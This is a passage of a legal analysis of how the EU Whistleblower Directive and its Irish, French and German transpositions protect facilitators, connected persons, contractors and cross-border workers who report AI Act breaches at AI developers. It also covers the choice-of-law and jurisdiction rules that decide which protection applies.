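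For example, a researcher works for an AI developer in Paris, and her partner works for the cloud company that rents the developer its servers. She reports that the developer hid a serious incident from the authorities. The developer asks the cloud company to take her partner off its account, and he loses his bonus. The couple don't have to be married, since relatives are only an example of connected persons. He also has the connection to her employer that recital 41 describes, because he works for one of its suppliers.

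If he worked for a company that had no dealings with the developer, the recital would not help him. But the article is the binding text, and it requires only that he could suffer retaliation in a work-related context. He would still be covered if his boss dismissed him as a favour to the developer's chief executive. He would not be covered if the developer only closed his personal chatbot account, because that has nothing to do with work.

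He may find it hard to prove why he lost the bonus. NEIWA reports that indirect retaliation is difficult to prove, particularly in countries that treat retaliation as a crime. The researcher could try bringing her own claim, because the loss of his bonus also reduces her household's income, the definition of retaliation includes indirect acts, and she benefits from the presumption. But her claim would cover only her own loss.

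A company that guesses wrong about who reported it may punish one of the reporter's colleagues. In the small company where only three people have access to the training logs, one of them might write to the AI Office, and the founder might dismiss another after the Office asks about the logs. The dismissed employee is a colleague of the reporter and lost her job because of the report, so Article 4(4)(b) covers her. She is in a stronger position than the engineer whose company blamed her for an AI agent's email, because here a person did report. But she has to show that someone did, which may be difficult if the reporter wants to stay anonymous.

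### Companies and evaluation organisations

Many freelancers work through a company of their own. Suppose a security consultant is the sole owner and only employee of a company, and an AI lab hires that company to test its network. After she reports a breach, the lab cancels the contract. Article 4(4)(c) extends protection to the company because she owns it. Without this provision, the lab could argue that it had done nothing to her and had only ended an agreement with another business.

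She should claim in her own name as well as the company's. She can invoke the presumption for her lost income, and the company can seek the rest of the lost fee, but they can't both recover the same money.

Suppose a nonprofit in Berlin tests a large developer's models before release. One of its evaluators, who qualifies as a reporting person, tells the AI Office that the developer has misrepresented the nonprofit's findings. The developer then ends the nonprofit's access to its models. The nonprofit is a legal entity that the evaluator works for, and recital 41 gives "denial of provision of services" as an example of retaliation against such an entity. The ban on retaliation should therefore apply even if the access was free.

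The Directive doesn't give evaluators a right to test anyone's models. A developer may end access for all outside testers to save money, or because a tester leaked results, but it may not end access because of the report. If the nonprofit can't use the presumption, it will need evidence such as emails, or the fact that the developer let every other tester continue. Retaliation is even harder to prove if the developer completes the current test but doesn't invite the nonprofit to the next one. Failing to invite it can be retaliation, but a company has many innocent reasons for choosing a different tester.

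Compensation may also come too late. If the developer releases the model in six weeks, the nonprofit needs a court to restore its access before then. Article 21(6) provides for interim relief, but only in accordance with national law. The Government Accountability Project gave ten member states, including Germany, no points for interim relief. A judge may hesitate to order a company to hand over an unreleased model after only a preliminary hearing.

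The nonprofit's protection can depend on who signs the report. If it complains to the AI Office only in its own name, there may be no reporting person for it to be connected with, in which case Article 4(4)(c) doesn't protect it. If its director also reports the breach as an individual, the director can be a reporting person and the nonprofit a connected entity. The Government Accountability Project makes the same point about the heads of organisations generally.

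### When there is no report, or the report doesn't qualify

The Directive does not make clear whether a helper is protected if nobody ever reports. Suppose the company catches the infrastructure engineer exporting the access records and dismisses her, and the security engineer is then too afraid to report. Article 5(8) protects someone who assists "a reporting person", which Article 5(7) defines as a person who reports or publicly discloses. Retaliation must also be "prompted by" a report or disclosure. On a literal reading, the infrastructure engineer is not protected, because the security engineer never became a reporting person.

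The Government Accountability Project argues that protection should cover preparing a report, because nothing in the Directive says protection begins only with a formal report. It found that five countries and Belgium's public sector protect people only once they report. In the Czech Republic, this limit comes from a 2025 court decision. The argument makes practical sense, since responsible people check their facts before they accuse anyone, but the Directive's definitions are an obstacle to it. The company might face a penalty for hindering a report, but that would not get the infrastructure engineer her job back.

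She might also argue that a report already existed, because the broad definition of internal reporting could include what the security engineer told her when asking for the records. A court may well find this argument strained. Consulting a union carries less risk, because Article 3(4) preserves national rules that protect workers who consult one.

Koivula and Koch advise insiders to seek help early, so the help often begins before any report exists. An insider can shorten the time between the two by sending a brief report as soon as there are reasonable grounds for suspicion and adding the detailed evidence later.

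It is also unclear whether a helper stays protected if the reporter fails the conditions in Article 6. Suppose the two engineers prepare a confidential report for the AI Office, but the security engineer posts the records on social media instead. She probably loses her protection, unless an exception in Article 15 applies. The company could then argue that her colleague is not protected either, because a helper's protection depends on the reporter's.

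The colleague probably keeps her own protection. Article 6 sets conditions for "reporting persons", and Article 4(4) doesn't repeat them for anyone else. The security engineer still counts as a reporting person, because the definition includes people who publicly disclose information, whether or not they follow the rules in Article 15. People would also be less willing to help if they could lose their protection through someone else's decision. The colleague's immunity from lawsuits is less secure, since Article 21(7) covers only reports and disclosures "under this Directive".

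The colleague's position is worse if the report contained no information on a breach, for example if it said only that the company was moving too fast. The security engineer would then not even meet the definition of a reporting person, so the colleague could not be a facilitator. If the engineer had invented the facts, a court would probably ask whether the colleague knew.

A colleague who has seen the evidence herself can send the AI Office her own report, anonymously if she prefers, so that she doesn't depend on someone else's. The researcher's partner at the cloud company can't do this if he knows nothing about the breach.

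## How Irish, French and German law change who is protected

A colleague who sends the AI Office her own report becomes a reporting person under the Directive. But if her company dismisses her for it, she will normally have to sue under her country's statute, because a directive is addressed to the member states. The European Court of Justice held in *Marshall* (1986) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party.

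In *Faccini Dori* (1994), a consumer signed up for an English correspondence course near Milan's central railway station and changed her mind a few days later. An EU directive gave consumers at least seven days to cancel such contracts, but Italy had not transposed it. The Court held that she could not rely on the directive against the company. An unpaid red-teamer whose country left volunteers out of its whistleblower law faces the same problem if she sues an AI developer.

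A volunteer whom the national statute doesn't clearly cover still has some options. Under *Marleasing* (1990), national judges must interpret national law in line with a directive as far as possible. If the statute protects people who "work for" a company, a judge can include her. If it protects only people with an employment contract, the judge probably can't. She could also sue the state for failing to transpose the Directive properly, but she would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. She could invoke the Directive's clear and precise rules directly only against a public employer, such as a public university, and most AI developers are private companies.

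National law can also be more generous than the Directive. Article 1 of the Directive describes its rules as "common minimum standards". Article 25 lets member states adopt more favourable rules and forbids them to use transposition as a reason to reduce existing protection.

Ireland, France and Germany matter most because many AI companies employ people there. OpenAI announced offices in Dublin in 2023, Paris in 2024 and Munich in 2025. Anthropic has an office in Dublin and announced in November 2025 that it would open others in Paris and Munich. Google and Meta run their European businesses from Dublin, Mistral AI has its headquarters in Paris, and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs is based in Freiburg.

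| | Ireland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Anyone who "is or was an employee" | Members of staff | Anyone who learned of the breach in connection with their professional activity |
| Contractors | People who work under "any other contract" for services | Outside collaborators, contractors, subcontractors and their staff | Same general rule |
| Shareholders | Anyone who "is or was a shareholder" | Shareholders, partners and holders of voting rights | Not named, so they need a link to their professional activity |
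| Job applicants | People who learn of the breach "during a recruitment process" | Candidates who learned of the breach through their application | People who learned of the breach in the run-up to professional activity |
| Former staff | Same rule as employees | Covered if they learned of the breach in the job | Same general rule |
| Helpers | Individuals who assist confidentially | Individuals and private non-profit bodies | Individuals who assist confidentially |

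### How each country defines a whistleblower

Ireland has the most detailed definition, in section 3 of the Protected Disclosures Act. The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014) reproduces the section with the amendments that took effect in January 2023. The Act protects a "worker", meaning an individual who works in the private or public sector and "acquired information on relevant wrongdoings in a work-related context". Ten categories follow the word "includes", so the list is open, like the Directive's.

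The Act's definition of "worker" includes shareholders and job applicants. A shareholder's "employer" is the company whose shares she holds, and an applicant's is whoever ran the recruitment. Under section 3(3), words that appear in both the Act and the Directive have the same meaning in both, unless the Act shows a contrary intention. This makes it easier for an Irish judge to follow EU law when deciding, for example, who counts as a volunteer.

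Irish law also has an exception that could deny protection to people who test AI models for a living. Under section 5(5), a matter is not a relevant wrongdoing if the worker or her employer has the function of "detect[ing], investigat[ing] or prosecut[ing]" it, unless it involves an act or omission by the employer. A safety researcher who reports her own company is unaffected, because the breach is her employer's. But if she works for an evaluation organisation and reports the lab whose model she tested, the lab could argue that finding such problems was her job. The exception makes most sense for police officers and regulators, and the Directive contains nothing like it, so an Irish court should read it narrowly.

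France covers the most people. The Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022) transposed the Directive by amending the Sapin II law of 2016, France's main whistleblower statute. Under the new Article 6, a whistleblower is any natural person who reports or discloses certain information "in good faith" and "without direct financial consideration". The information can be about any breach of EU law, so breaches of the AI Act are covered even though Article 6 doesn't name it. A person who did not obtain the information through work must have had personal knowledge of it.

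French law therefore protects many people whom the Directive does not. In France, the university scientist who finds that a public chatbot breaks the AI Act's transparency rules can report this to the AI Office and be protected even though she has no contact with the developer, because Article 6 does not require any. So can a subscriber who discovers the same thing at home. The recruiter whose cousin told her over dinner about falsified documents at another lab is still unprotected, because she knows about them only from him.

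People who learned of a breach outside work can report it to an authority, but the protection for internal reports covers only information from work. If they want to go public at once because of a danger, the danger must be "serious and imminent", whereas people with information from work need only show an "imminent or manifest" danger to the public interest.

The payment condition replaced a broader requirement in the 2016 law that whistleblowers act disinterestedly. It should not exclude someone just because she earns a salary for finding faults, since the salary pays for her work and not for the report. A bug-bounty hunter's case is less clear, because the company pays her for telling it about a flaw. If she then reports the flaw to an authority without payment, she has a good argument that the second report meets the condition.

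The Directive makes a whistleblower's motives irrelevant, but French law requires "good faith". This difference may matter little, because French courts in employment cases have long treated an employee as acting in bad faith only if she knew that the facts she reported were false. If they apply the same test to this requirement, an engineer with a grudge and accurate evidence remains protected.

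Germany has the shortest definition. Section 1 of the Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz (*Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen*, 2023) protects natural persons who, in connection with their professional activity or in the run-up to it (*im Zusammenhang mit ihrer beruflichen Tätigkeit oder im Vorfeld*), obtained information on breaches. The *Formulierungshilfe Entwurf Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*, a draft from March 2023, describes this as covering in principle everyone who learns of breaches in their professional environment.

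A definition without a list can't omit a category by mistake, but it gives people less specific wording to rely on. Unpaid red-teamers would have to argue that their testing is "professional" activity. That argument should succeed, because the Directive explicitly mentions volunteers and a German court has to take that into account.

German law also repeats the Directive's rule that the breach must be at the person's own organisation or at one they come into contact with through work, so the university scientist faces the same doubt in Munich as under the Directive. Section 3 of the Irish Act doesn't repeat the rule. In Dublin she would only have to show that she learned of the breach through her work and could suffer retaliation at work, which would be easy to show if the chatbot's developer funds her department.

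### Contractors, shareholders and applicants

None of the three definitions refers to Article 49 of the EU treaty, so a lab can't use that reference to exclude a Brazilian consultant. The Irish Act covers anyone who undertakes to perform work or services for another party's business, "whether personally or otherwise", so the consultant remains a worker even if her contract lets her send a substitute.

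Irish law is less clear about a consultant who works through her own company, since the company, not the consultant, has promised the work. The category for people supplied by a third party may not cover her either, because it applies only if someone else largely determined the terms of her engagement. She would then have to rely on the opening words of the definition, which cover any individual who learned of the wrongdoing through work.

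Unlike the Directive, French law gives contractors access to the company's own reporting procedure. Article 8 of the Sapin II law lets outside collaborators, contractors, subcontractors and their staff report internally, along with shareholders, directors, applicants and former staff. The annotator at an outsourcing firm could therefore use the client's channel if French law applied to her. German companies only have to open their channels to their own staff and to agency workers placed with them.

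If a French company has no internal procedure, the same article lets people in these categories report to a direct or indirect superior, to the employer or to a person the employer has designated. Telling the founder about a breach at a ten-person Paris start-up with no such procedure is therefore an internal report. The researcher in Dublin in the earlier example, by contrast, couldn't be sure that the email to her manager counted.

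The three countries also treat shareholders differently. Suppose the former engineer who invested in a start-up and advises its founder sold her shares last year, and now wants to report what she learned from the monthly updates. In Ireland she still belongs to a named category, because the Act covers anyone who "was" a shareholder. In Germany she has to connect the information with her professional activity, and she can, because advising start-ups is part of her work. Someone who only put her savings into the company would find that hard to do.

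The Irish Act names shareholders but does not protect all of them, because section 5 also requires the person to have acquired the information in a work-related context. The dentist in Lyon with ten shares would therefore probably be unprotected if she lived in Cork. Under French law, she can argue that she has personal knowledge because she compared the developer's filings with its training-data summary herself. The developer would reply that she knows only what it published and not how it trained the model.

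The Irish Act settles two doubts about people who have not started work. It covers anyone who learns of wrongdoing "during a recruitment process", whether or not the company hires them, and anyone who learns of it during other pre-contractual negotiations. A founder who discovers wrongdoing while selling her company to an AI developer is therefore protected, even if she never intended to work for the buyer. The German phrase "in the run-up to" professional activity fits applicants well but fits her less well, so in Germany she would do better to rely on her current work as head of her own company.

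France has the clearest rule against rejecting applicants because they reported a breach, which is the retaliation they are most likely to face. Its 2022 law added an article to the labour code that forbids companies to exclude anyone from a recruitment procedure or a traineeship for this reason. Under section 37 of Germany's whistleblower act, a researcher whom a Munich lab refuses to hire or promote because of her report can claim compensation, but not the job or promotion itself.

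Former staff have fewer such problems. Irish law expressly covers them with the words "is or was", and Article 8 of the French law expressly covers them if they obtained the information through the job. The German definition doesn't require the professional activity to be ongoing. An engineer who leaves and then hears about a new breach from an old colleague gains little from any of these laws, because she neither learned of it through her work nor saw it herself.

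### Helpers and connected organisations

The Directive protects only natural persons as facilitators. France also protects private non-profit legal persons, such as support groups and trade unions, that help a whistleblower make a report. A French support group that loses its funding because it helped a whistleblower therefore has a claim of its own. The French bill originally extended this protection to legal persons in general. Sylvain Waserman, the member of parliament who steered the bill, restricted it to non-profit bodies in *Amendement n° CL132* (2021), following recommendations from the employers' federation Medef and from Transparency International.

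French law doesn't require a facilitator's help to be confidential or to take place in a work-related context, so a lawyer or adviser doesn't have to show a connection with the AI company. But the facilitator must have helped with a report made "in compliance with" the articles that define a whistleblower and govern reporting. If the security engineer posts the access records on social media instead of reporting, the company could argue that the colleague who helped her did not assist a lawful report.

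The colleague would have a better case in Germany, where the conditions for protecting a helper depend on what the helper knew, not on how the reporter later behaved. Section 34 of the German act protects an individual who confidentially assists a reporting person. The information must be correct and the breach must fall within the act, but for either condition it is enough that the helper had sufficient reason to believe it was met.

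France gives more protection to a helper who copies documents. A whistleblower who takes documents containing information she learned of lawfully is not criminally liable if she meets the conditions for reporting, and the criminal code extends this immunity to accomplices. The colleague who exports the access records for the security engineer could therefore claim immunity if the company accused her of theft. She would still need to show that the engineer learned of the information lawfully and then reported it properly.

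In Ireland a facilitator must be an individual, but section 13 of the Act may still protect organisations. It gives a person a right to sue anyone who causes her detriment because she "or a third person" made a protected disclosure. In Irish statutes a "person" normally includes a company. A support group that loses its funding because of someone else's report could therefore try to sue, and so could a whistleblower's partner who loses his bonus because of the report.

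German law makes proof somewhat easier for that partner. It protects connected third parties who have suffered reprisals at work "unless" the reprisals were not based on the report, and German lawyers usually read such wording as placing the burden of proof on the other side. In France he has to show that he risks retaliation from his employer, his client or the recipient of his services. This fits his case, since his employer withheld the bonus.

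French law may be narrower than the Directive in one respect. Its rule on connected organisations refers to entities "controlled" by the whistleblower, then to entities she works for or has a professional link with. A court could treat these as alternatives, as the Directive does, or require control in every case. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) mentions only "legal persons controlled by the whistleblower" in its summary of French law.

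The narrower reading would protect a security consultant's one-woman company but not a nonprofit that loses access to a lab's models because one of its evaluators reported the lab. The nonprofit could still gain protection as a facilitator by helping the evaluator with the report.

### Faulty transposition and the evaluation of the Directive

In its 2024 report, the European Commission compared the text of national laws with the Directive but did not examine how well the laws worked. Besides the missing categories and narrowed definitions already mentioned, it found that a few member states had turned the open list of protected people in Article 4(1) into a closed one. In those countries, a researcher whom a foundation pays to work at an AI lab must fit one of the listed categories to be protected by these laws.

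The Commission also found that some states did not properly cover facilitators or connected third persons, and that some offered remedies to only some of the people entitled to protection. In one state, the employer's duty to disprove retaliation lasts only two years. A company there could wait until the two years end and then dismiss the whistleblower without having to disprove retaliation.

The Commission's report rarely names the countries at fault, so it doesn't establish whether Irish, French or German law is defective. None of the three laws has a closed list of who counts as a whistleblower. The French definition of a facilitator has one of the faults the Commission describes, because it omits the requirement that the help be confidential, but this omission mostly benefits people who assist a whistleblower.

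The Commission opened an evaluation of the Directive itself in August 2025. Its questionnaire ran from 28 January to 22 April 2026, according to the Whistleblowing International Network. The Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the completion date.

The evaluation was still under way on 27 November 2026, when the Commission's expert group met in Brussels. The group's agenda included preliminary findings from a supporting study, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission. The Commission has therefore not yet concluded whether Article 4 should change. It has said its final report will consider amendments, including extending the Directive to further EU acts or areas.

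NEIWA asked for guidance on what "shareholders" means, which would help investors like the dentist. The EESC surveyed 40 organisations in Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania. Twenty-six thought that their national law effectively protected the people listed in Article 4, seven disagreed and seven were unsure.

The French answers were less favourable, although French law covers many people. Of the nine French organisations that responded, five considered the protection effective and three did not. All nine said the authorities and courts lacked the resources to enforce it. Nine organisations are too few to measure how well the law works, but their answers suggest that a broad definition does not help much if a whistleblower has to wait years for a judgment.

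### A freelance evaluator in Dublin, Paris and Munich

Suppose an AI developer hires a freelance evaluator for three months and, as in the earlier malware example, hides her findings from the AI Office. She lives and works in the country whose law applies, and she signed her contract directly with the developer. In October 2026, with help from a nonprofit support group, she reports the developer to the AI Office for hiding her findings. The developer ends her contract a month early and hires someone else to test its next model. All three countries protect reports to the competent EU bodies, so she did not need to go to a national authority first.

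**Ireland.** The evaluator is a worker because she performs services under a contract for the developer's business. The developer counts as her employer, so the exception for problems it is her job to detect does not apply. If an evaluation organisation had hired her instead, the developer could invoke the exception. She would reply that her job was to test the model, not to check what the developer told regulators.

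The Irish list of penalties includes ending a contract for services early and failing to renew a "temporary employment contract". The Act requires references to employment to be read in line with its broad definition of a worker, so the freelancer can argue that failing to hire her again was also a penalty. According to a minister's statement published by the Oireachtas (2014), Ireland's parliament, workers who are not employees can sue in tort, which means bringing a civil claim for the harm they suffered. The support group would have to rely on section 13 if the developer retaliated against it.

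**France.** She is an outside collaborator and could also have used the developer's internal procedure, if it has one. Her fee does not disqualify her, because it was for testing the model and nobody paid her to write to the AI Office. The situation would be different if a rival lab had paid her to report.

French law prohibits ending her contract early and makes any retaliatory decision void. It also lists failure to renew a "temporary contract" as a form of retaliation, in a provision that applies to people who are not employees. If the developer had hired her regularly, she therefore has a good argument that it cannot deny her the next project because of her report. If the report has seriously damaged her finances, the judge can order the developer to pay her an advance for living expenses during the case. The support group is protected as a facilitator.

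**Germany.** She is clearly covered because she obtained the information through her professional activity and the contract put her in contact with the developer. German law defines reprisals in general terms, as unjustified work-related disadvantages that are a reaction to a report, so losing the next project can qualify without being specifically listed.

If she proves that the developer gave the next project to someone else because of her report, she can claim compensation for losing it, but section 37 excludes a right to a new contract. An adviser at the support group who helped her confidentially may be protected as an individual. The group itself can't be a facilitator in Germany, so to be protected it would have to argue that helping her made it an organisation with a professional connection to her.

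## Which country's law protects a worker

The freelance evaluator in the last example lived and worked in the country whose law protected her. Many people at AI companies have more complicated arrangements. An American may work in Dublin under a contract that specifies California law, and a company with no European office may employ an engineer who works from her flat in Lisbon. Recital 37 of the Directive makes citizenship irrelevant, but no article specifies where a person has to work, or where her employer has to be based, for the Directive to cover her.

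Because the Directive depends on national laws, a worker must find out which country's whistleblower law applies to her and which country's courts will hear her claim. Two general EU regulations on cross-border disputes settle most of this. Rome I determines which law applies to a contract, and Brussels I bis determines which courts can hear a case.

### Finding the applicable law

The European Union's *Rome I Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* lets the parties to a contract choose the law that governs it. A San Francisco company and an engineer in Dublin can therefore agree on California law. But Article 8 limits the effect of that choice for employees, who rarely get to negotiate it. An employee keeps any protection she would have had without the choice if it comes from rules that "cannot be derogated from by agreement", meaning rules a contract can't exclude.

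A court therefore has to work out which law would have applied if the contract had not chosen one. Aldricus' *The law applicable to individual employment contracts* describes the tests in Article 8 as a hierarchy:

- The court first looks for the country in which the employee habitually works or, failing that, from which she works.
- If there is no such country, it applies the law of the country where the place of business that hired her is located.
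- If the contract as a whole is more closely connected with another country, it applies that country's law instead.

Most cases depend on where the worker habitually works. A researcher who spends four days a week in a Dublin office and one at home in Belfast habitually works in Ireland, even though Belfast is outside the EU. A sales engineer based in Munich who spends much of the week with customers in Vienna and Zurich probably works from Germany.

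Irish whistleblower law still protects the engineer in Dublin, because the Directive bars contracts from waiving the rights it gives. California law governs the rest of her contract, and she can also rely on it where it protects her better.

Pomart and Blaschczyk (2022) describe a French case in which an employee had worked in France for 40 years on a contract under Moroccan law. In December 2021 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for employment cases, confirmed that the mandatory French rules on ending an employment contract applied because they were more favourable to the employee. The court applied the 1980 Rome Convention, which preceded Rome I and had the same rule. A whistleblower who loses her job would make the same argument, although this dispute was not about whistleblowing.

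The company's best reply is that the contract is more closely connected with California. In *Schlecker* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted that a closer connection can outweigh even the place where an employee has long worked, and it gave weight to where the employee pays income tax and is covered by social security. This argument is weak against an engineer who was hired in Dublin and pays Irish tax, but stronger against one who moved there from San Francisco and stayed on the American payroll and pension plan.

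Rome I doesn't bind Denmark. Danish courts still apply the 1980 Convention, so an employee in Copenhagen should get much the same result.

### Suing a foreign employer

Irish protection would be much less useful to the engineer if she had to go to San Francisco to enforce it. Under Article 21 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), known as Brussels I bis, an employee can sue where she habitually works or last did so, even if her employer is based outside the EU. According to Lexgo's *Non EU employers now more exposed to employment litigation*, this has applied since 10 January 2015 even to US companies with no place of business in the EU. A contract clause that sends all disputes to American courts doesn't remove the employee's right to sue there. Article 23 gives effect to such a clause only if the parties agreed to it after the dispute arose, or if it lets the employee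 sue in additional courts.

If the foreign employer has a branch in a member state, Article 20 treats the employer as based there for disputes about the branch's operations. The category of "branch, agency or other establishment" is broad. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-154/11 Ahmed Mahamdia v Algeria* (2012) concerned a driver at Algeria's embassy in Berlin who contested his dismissal. Algeria claimed immunity as a foreign state. The Court treated the embassy as an establishment and held that the driver could sue in Germany if his job did not involve exercising public powers. An AI company's sales office in Munich would much more clearly count as an establishment.

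Article 22 of Brussels I bis requires an employer to sue an employee in the member state where she lives, but the regulation binds only courts in the EU, so the company could still sue the engineer in San Francisco for breach of confidence.

### EU branches of foreign companies

A branch is part of the foreign company, whereas a subsidiary is a separate company under local law. Freshfields' *Whistleblowing in the EU, what now?* (2021) concluded that EU branches of non-EU groups appeared to be outside the Directive's scope, because the Directive refers to a "legal entity" and a branch isn't one. The law firm added that this exclusion was probably unintended.

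Freshfields' point is about larger companies' duty to set up an internal reporting channel. Even for that duty, the point is open to question, because the American company that owns the branch is itself a legal entity and may have thousands of workers.

If an engineer at the Munich branch of a Delaware company is unsure whether the company's global hotline counts as an internal channel, she should report to an authority instead. The branch's staff keep their protection whether or not the hotline counts, because Article 4 of the Directive doesn't require their employer to be a European company.

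### Why contractors are more exposed

Article 8 of Rome I covers only individual employment contracts. A freelancer's contract falls under the general rule in Article 3, so if an AI lab's standard terms specify California law, that law normally governs the whole contract. If the contract doesn't specify a law, Article 4 applies the law of the country where the freelancer habitually lives, so French law would govern the contract of an evaluator living in Paris.

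If the lab directs her work so closely that she is really an employee, she is back under Article 8.

If she is a genuine freelancer, her protection can depend on which company hired her. Under Article 3(4), choosing a non-EU law doesn't displace mandatory EU rules if all the other relevant elements of the situation are in the EU. This helps an evaluator in Paris whose client is the lab's subsidiary in Dublin. It probably doesn't help if she signed with the parent company in San Francisco, because one important element is then in California.

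Her remaining argument under Rome I relies on Article 9, which covers "overriding mandatory provisions". These are rules that a country regards as so crucial to its public interests, such as its political, social or economic organisation, that they apply whatever law governs the contract. A French court can always apply France's own overriding rules. But under recital 37, courts should interpret this category more narrowly than the category of rules that a contract can't exclude, so the Directive's ban on waivers doesn't by itself make its protections overriding.

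The closest precedent is *Ingmar GB Ltd v Eaton Leonard Technologies Inc*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2000. A self-employed commercial agent worked in the United Kingdom, then a member state, for a California company under a contract that specified California law. An EU directive gives commercial agents a right to payment when their contract ends. The Court held that the agent could claim this payment despite the choice of California law.

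The evaluator's position is similar, since she is also self-employed, works in the EU and has a Californian client. She can also argue that the Directive serves a public interest, the enforcement of EU law. If a choice-of-law clause could override it, a lab could remove protection from all its outside evaluators by changing its standard terms. The lab would reply that *Ingmar* was about fair competition between agents, and that courts should use Article 9 only in exceptional circumstances. The evaluator has the better argument, but the question is unsettled, so she would be taking a risk by relying on it.

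She might instead claim compensation for a wrong outside the contract, such as blacklisting. Another EU regulation, Rome II, normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, which would be France if she lost French clients. But it makes an exception when the wrong is manifestly more closely connected with another country, for instance through an existing contract, so the lab could still argue for California law.

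She may also have trouble finding a court. If her client is the Dublin subsidiary and the contract doesn't choose a court, she can sue in Ireland, where the subsidiary is based, or in France, where she provided her services. If her client is in San Francisco, Article 6 of Brussels I bis leaves the matter to national rules. French law lets French citizens sue foreign companies in France, and Article 6 extends this right to anyone domiciled in France, but she may waive it by signing a clause that chooses the San Francisco courts. Before signing, a freelancer who expects to see sensitive information should therefore ask to contract with an EU subsidiary under local law.

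Article 8 doesn't cover job applicants either, but they are better off than freelancers. Rome I excludes dealings before a contract and refers them to Article 12 of Rome II, which applies the law that would have governed the contract. An applicant for a job in Dublin can therefore argue for the Irish protection she would have had as an employee. Directors are in a weaker position, because Rome I also excludes questions of company law. Delaware law will normally decide whether shareholders can remove a director of a Delaware company, even if she lives in Berlin.

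### Does EU law have to govern the contract?

Koivula and Koch write that a person's professional relationship "must be governed by EU law" for the Directive to protect her. Kodama and Chen (2026) cite them in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide by the AI evaluation organisation METR for lab staff, and similarly write that from August 2026 the Directive protects employees "whose contracts are governed by EU law".

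Taken literally, this describes almost nobody at an AI company, because the EU has no general law of employment contracts. Contracts are governed by national law, such as Irish, French or German law, and EU law sets some of the rules that those national laws must contain.

Koivula and Koch make their statement more accurate by explaining that it includes people based in the EU on a non-EU contract and people based outside the EU on an EU employment contract. They are right about employees in the first group because of Article 8 of Rome I, but contractors in that group can't be as confident that they are covered.

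Kodama and Chen's shorter version leaves out this explanation and could mislead people. An engineer in Dublin might find a California-law clause in her contract, conclude that she has no protection and decide not to report. If she is an employee, her protection depends on where she habitually works.

The claim is weaker for people who work outside the EU on an EU contract. The best authority for it is the Court of Justice's *Ingrid Boukhalfa v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (1996). Boukhalfa was a Belgian who lived permanently in Algiers and had worked in the passport section of the German embassy there since 1982. German law gave local staff with German nationality the terms of German collective agreements, but put other local staff under Algerian conditions. She argued that this was nationality discrimination, which EU free movement law prohibits. Germany replied that EU law didn't apply to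 someone who had always worked outside the Community (now the EU).

The Court of Justice ruled in her favour, holding that EU rules can apply to work outside the EU if the employment relationship has a "sufficiently close link" with the law of a member state. Her employment had several such links. She had signed her contract in accordance with German law, and Algerian conditions applied to her only because of that law. The contract gave German courts jurisdiction over disputes, she belonged to the German state pension system, and she paid some German income tax. The ban on discrimination therefore covered every aspect of her employment that German law governed.

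The principle also applies outside embassies. The Court relied on its earlier ruling in *Aldewereld* (C-60/93), which concerned a person who lived in one member state and worked for a company established in another, but did all his work outside the EU. The Court held that working outside the EU was not enough to exclude him from EU free movement rules.

*Boukhalfa* gives whistleblowers abroad only limited support. The claimant was suing a member state and relied on a treaty rule that bound the state directly. An employee of a private AI company has to rely on a national statute and show that it applies to people who work abroad.

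Legalmondo's *Commercial Agents outside the EEA* (2017) discusses a later case in which a commercial agent worked in Turkey for a supplier in Belgium. The two had chosen Belgian law for their contract, but Belgium's statute on commercial agents protected only those based in Belgium. The Court found that EU law allowed this restriction. Choosing the law of an EU country therefore doesn't guarantee every protection in that country's statutes.

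### An American in Dublin and a Parisian in San Francisco

**The American in Dublin is protected** because she habitually works in Ireland, regardless of her nationality. She keeps the protection of Irish whistleblower law even though California law governs her contract, and she can sue her employer in Ireland.

Her shares are less secure if a subsidiary employs her and the American parent granted them. The parent can argue that the share agreement is not an employment contract and that Article 8 doesn't apply to it. She would reply that she received the shares as pay for her work in Dublin.

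**A researcher who normally works in Paris is still protected while she works temporarily in San Francisco.** Suppose an AI company in Paris sends her to its American parent for six months. In the fourth month she reports a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, and the company dismisses her. Under Article 8 of the Rome I Regulation, temporary work abroad doesn't change her habitual place of work. Under Recital 36, the work is temporary if the company expects her to resume work in France afterwards, and it can still be temporary if she signs a new contract with the American parent.

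She should keep any document that gives a return date or mentions the job waiting for her in Paris. Her claim to French protection weakens the longer she stays. If the company extends her assignment twice and gives her Paris job to someone else, her habitual place of work has probably moved to California.

The same rule works against an American employee sent from San Francisco to Dublin for six months. She still habitually works in California, so Article 8 doesn't guarantee her Irish protection. She would have to argue that the Irish statute applies to anyone working in Ireland, or that its rules override the law governing her contract. If she knows of a breach and expects to move to Dublin permanently, she is safer reporting it after the move.

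### A remote worker in Lisbon

If an American AI company with no subsidiary or branch in the EU employs an engineer who works from home in Lisbon, Portuguese law protects her because she habitually works in Portugal. She can also sue the company there, even if her contract specifies California law and courts.

Collecting the money may be harder than winning the case. If the company has no assets in the EU, she will have to ask an American court to recognise the Portuguese judgment. An order to reinstate her may be harder to enforce in the US than an award of money.

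The result may change if she moves between countries. If she spends three months in Lisbon, three in Bali and three in Mexico City, a court may find no habitual place of work. It would then look at the place of business that hired her, which is probably in California. A company could also object that she moved to Lisbon without permission and that her contract required her to work in San Francisco. She would have a better answer if her manager knew about the move and the company paid her through a Portuguese payroll.

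Companies without a local subsidiary often hire people abroad as contractors, or through a local firm that formally employs them. A contractor in Lisbon faces the same difficulties as the evaluator in Paris. An engineer hired through a Portuguese firm has a local employer and usually a local contract, so she has a claim in Portugal if the firm dismisses her for reporting. If the American company told the firm to dismiss her, she may want to sue it too, but it could deny ever employing her.

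### An employee in Singapore with an Irish contract

Suppose an AI company in Dublin employs a researcher who has lived and worked in Singapore for three years, under a contract that chooses Irish law. She reports that the company is selling a model in the EU without the required safety evaluations. Koivula and Koch would say that she is covered. She probably is if her ties to Ireland resemble Boukhalfa's ties to Germany, but the contract's choice of Irish law is not enough to be sure.

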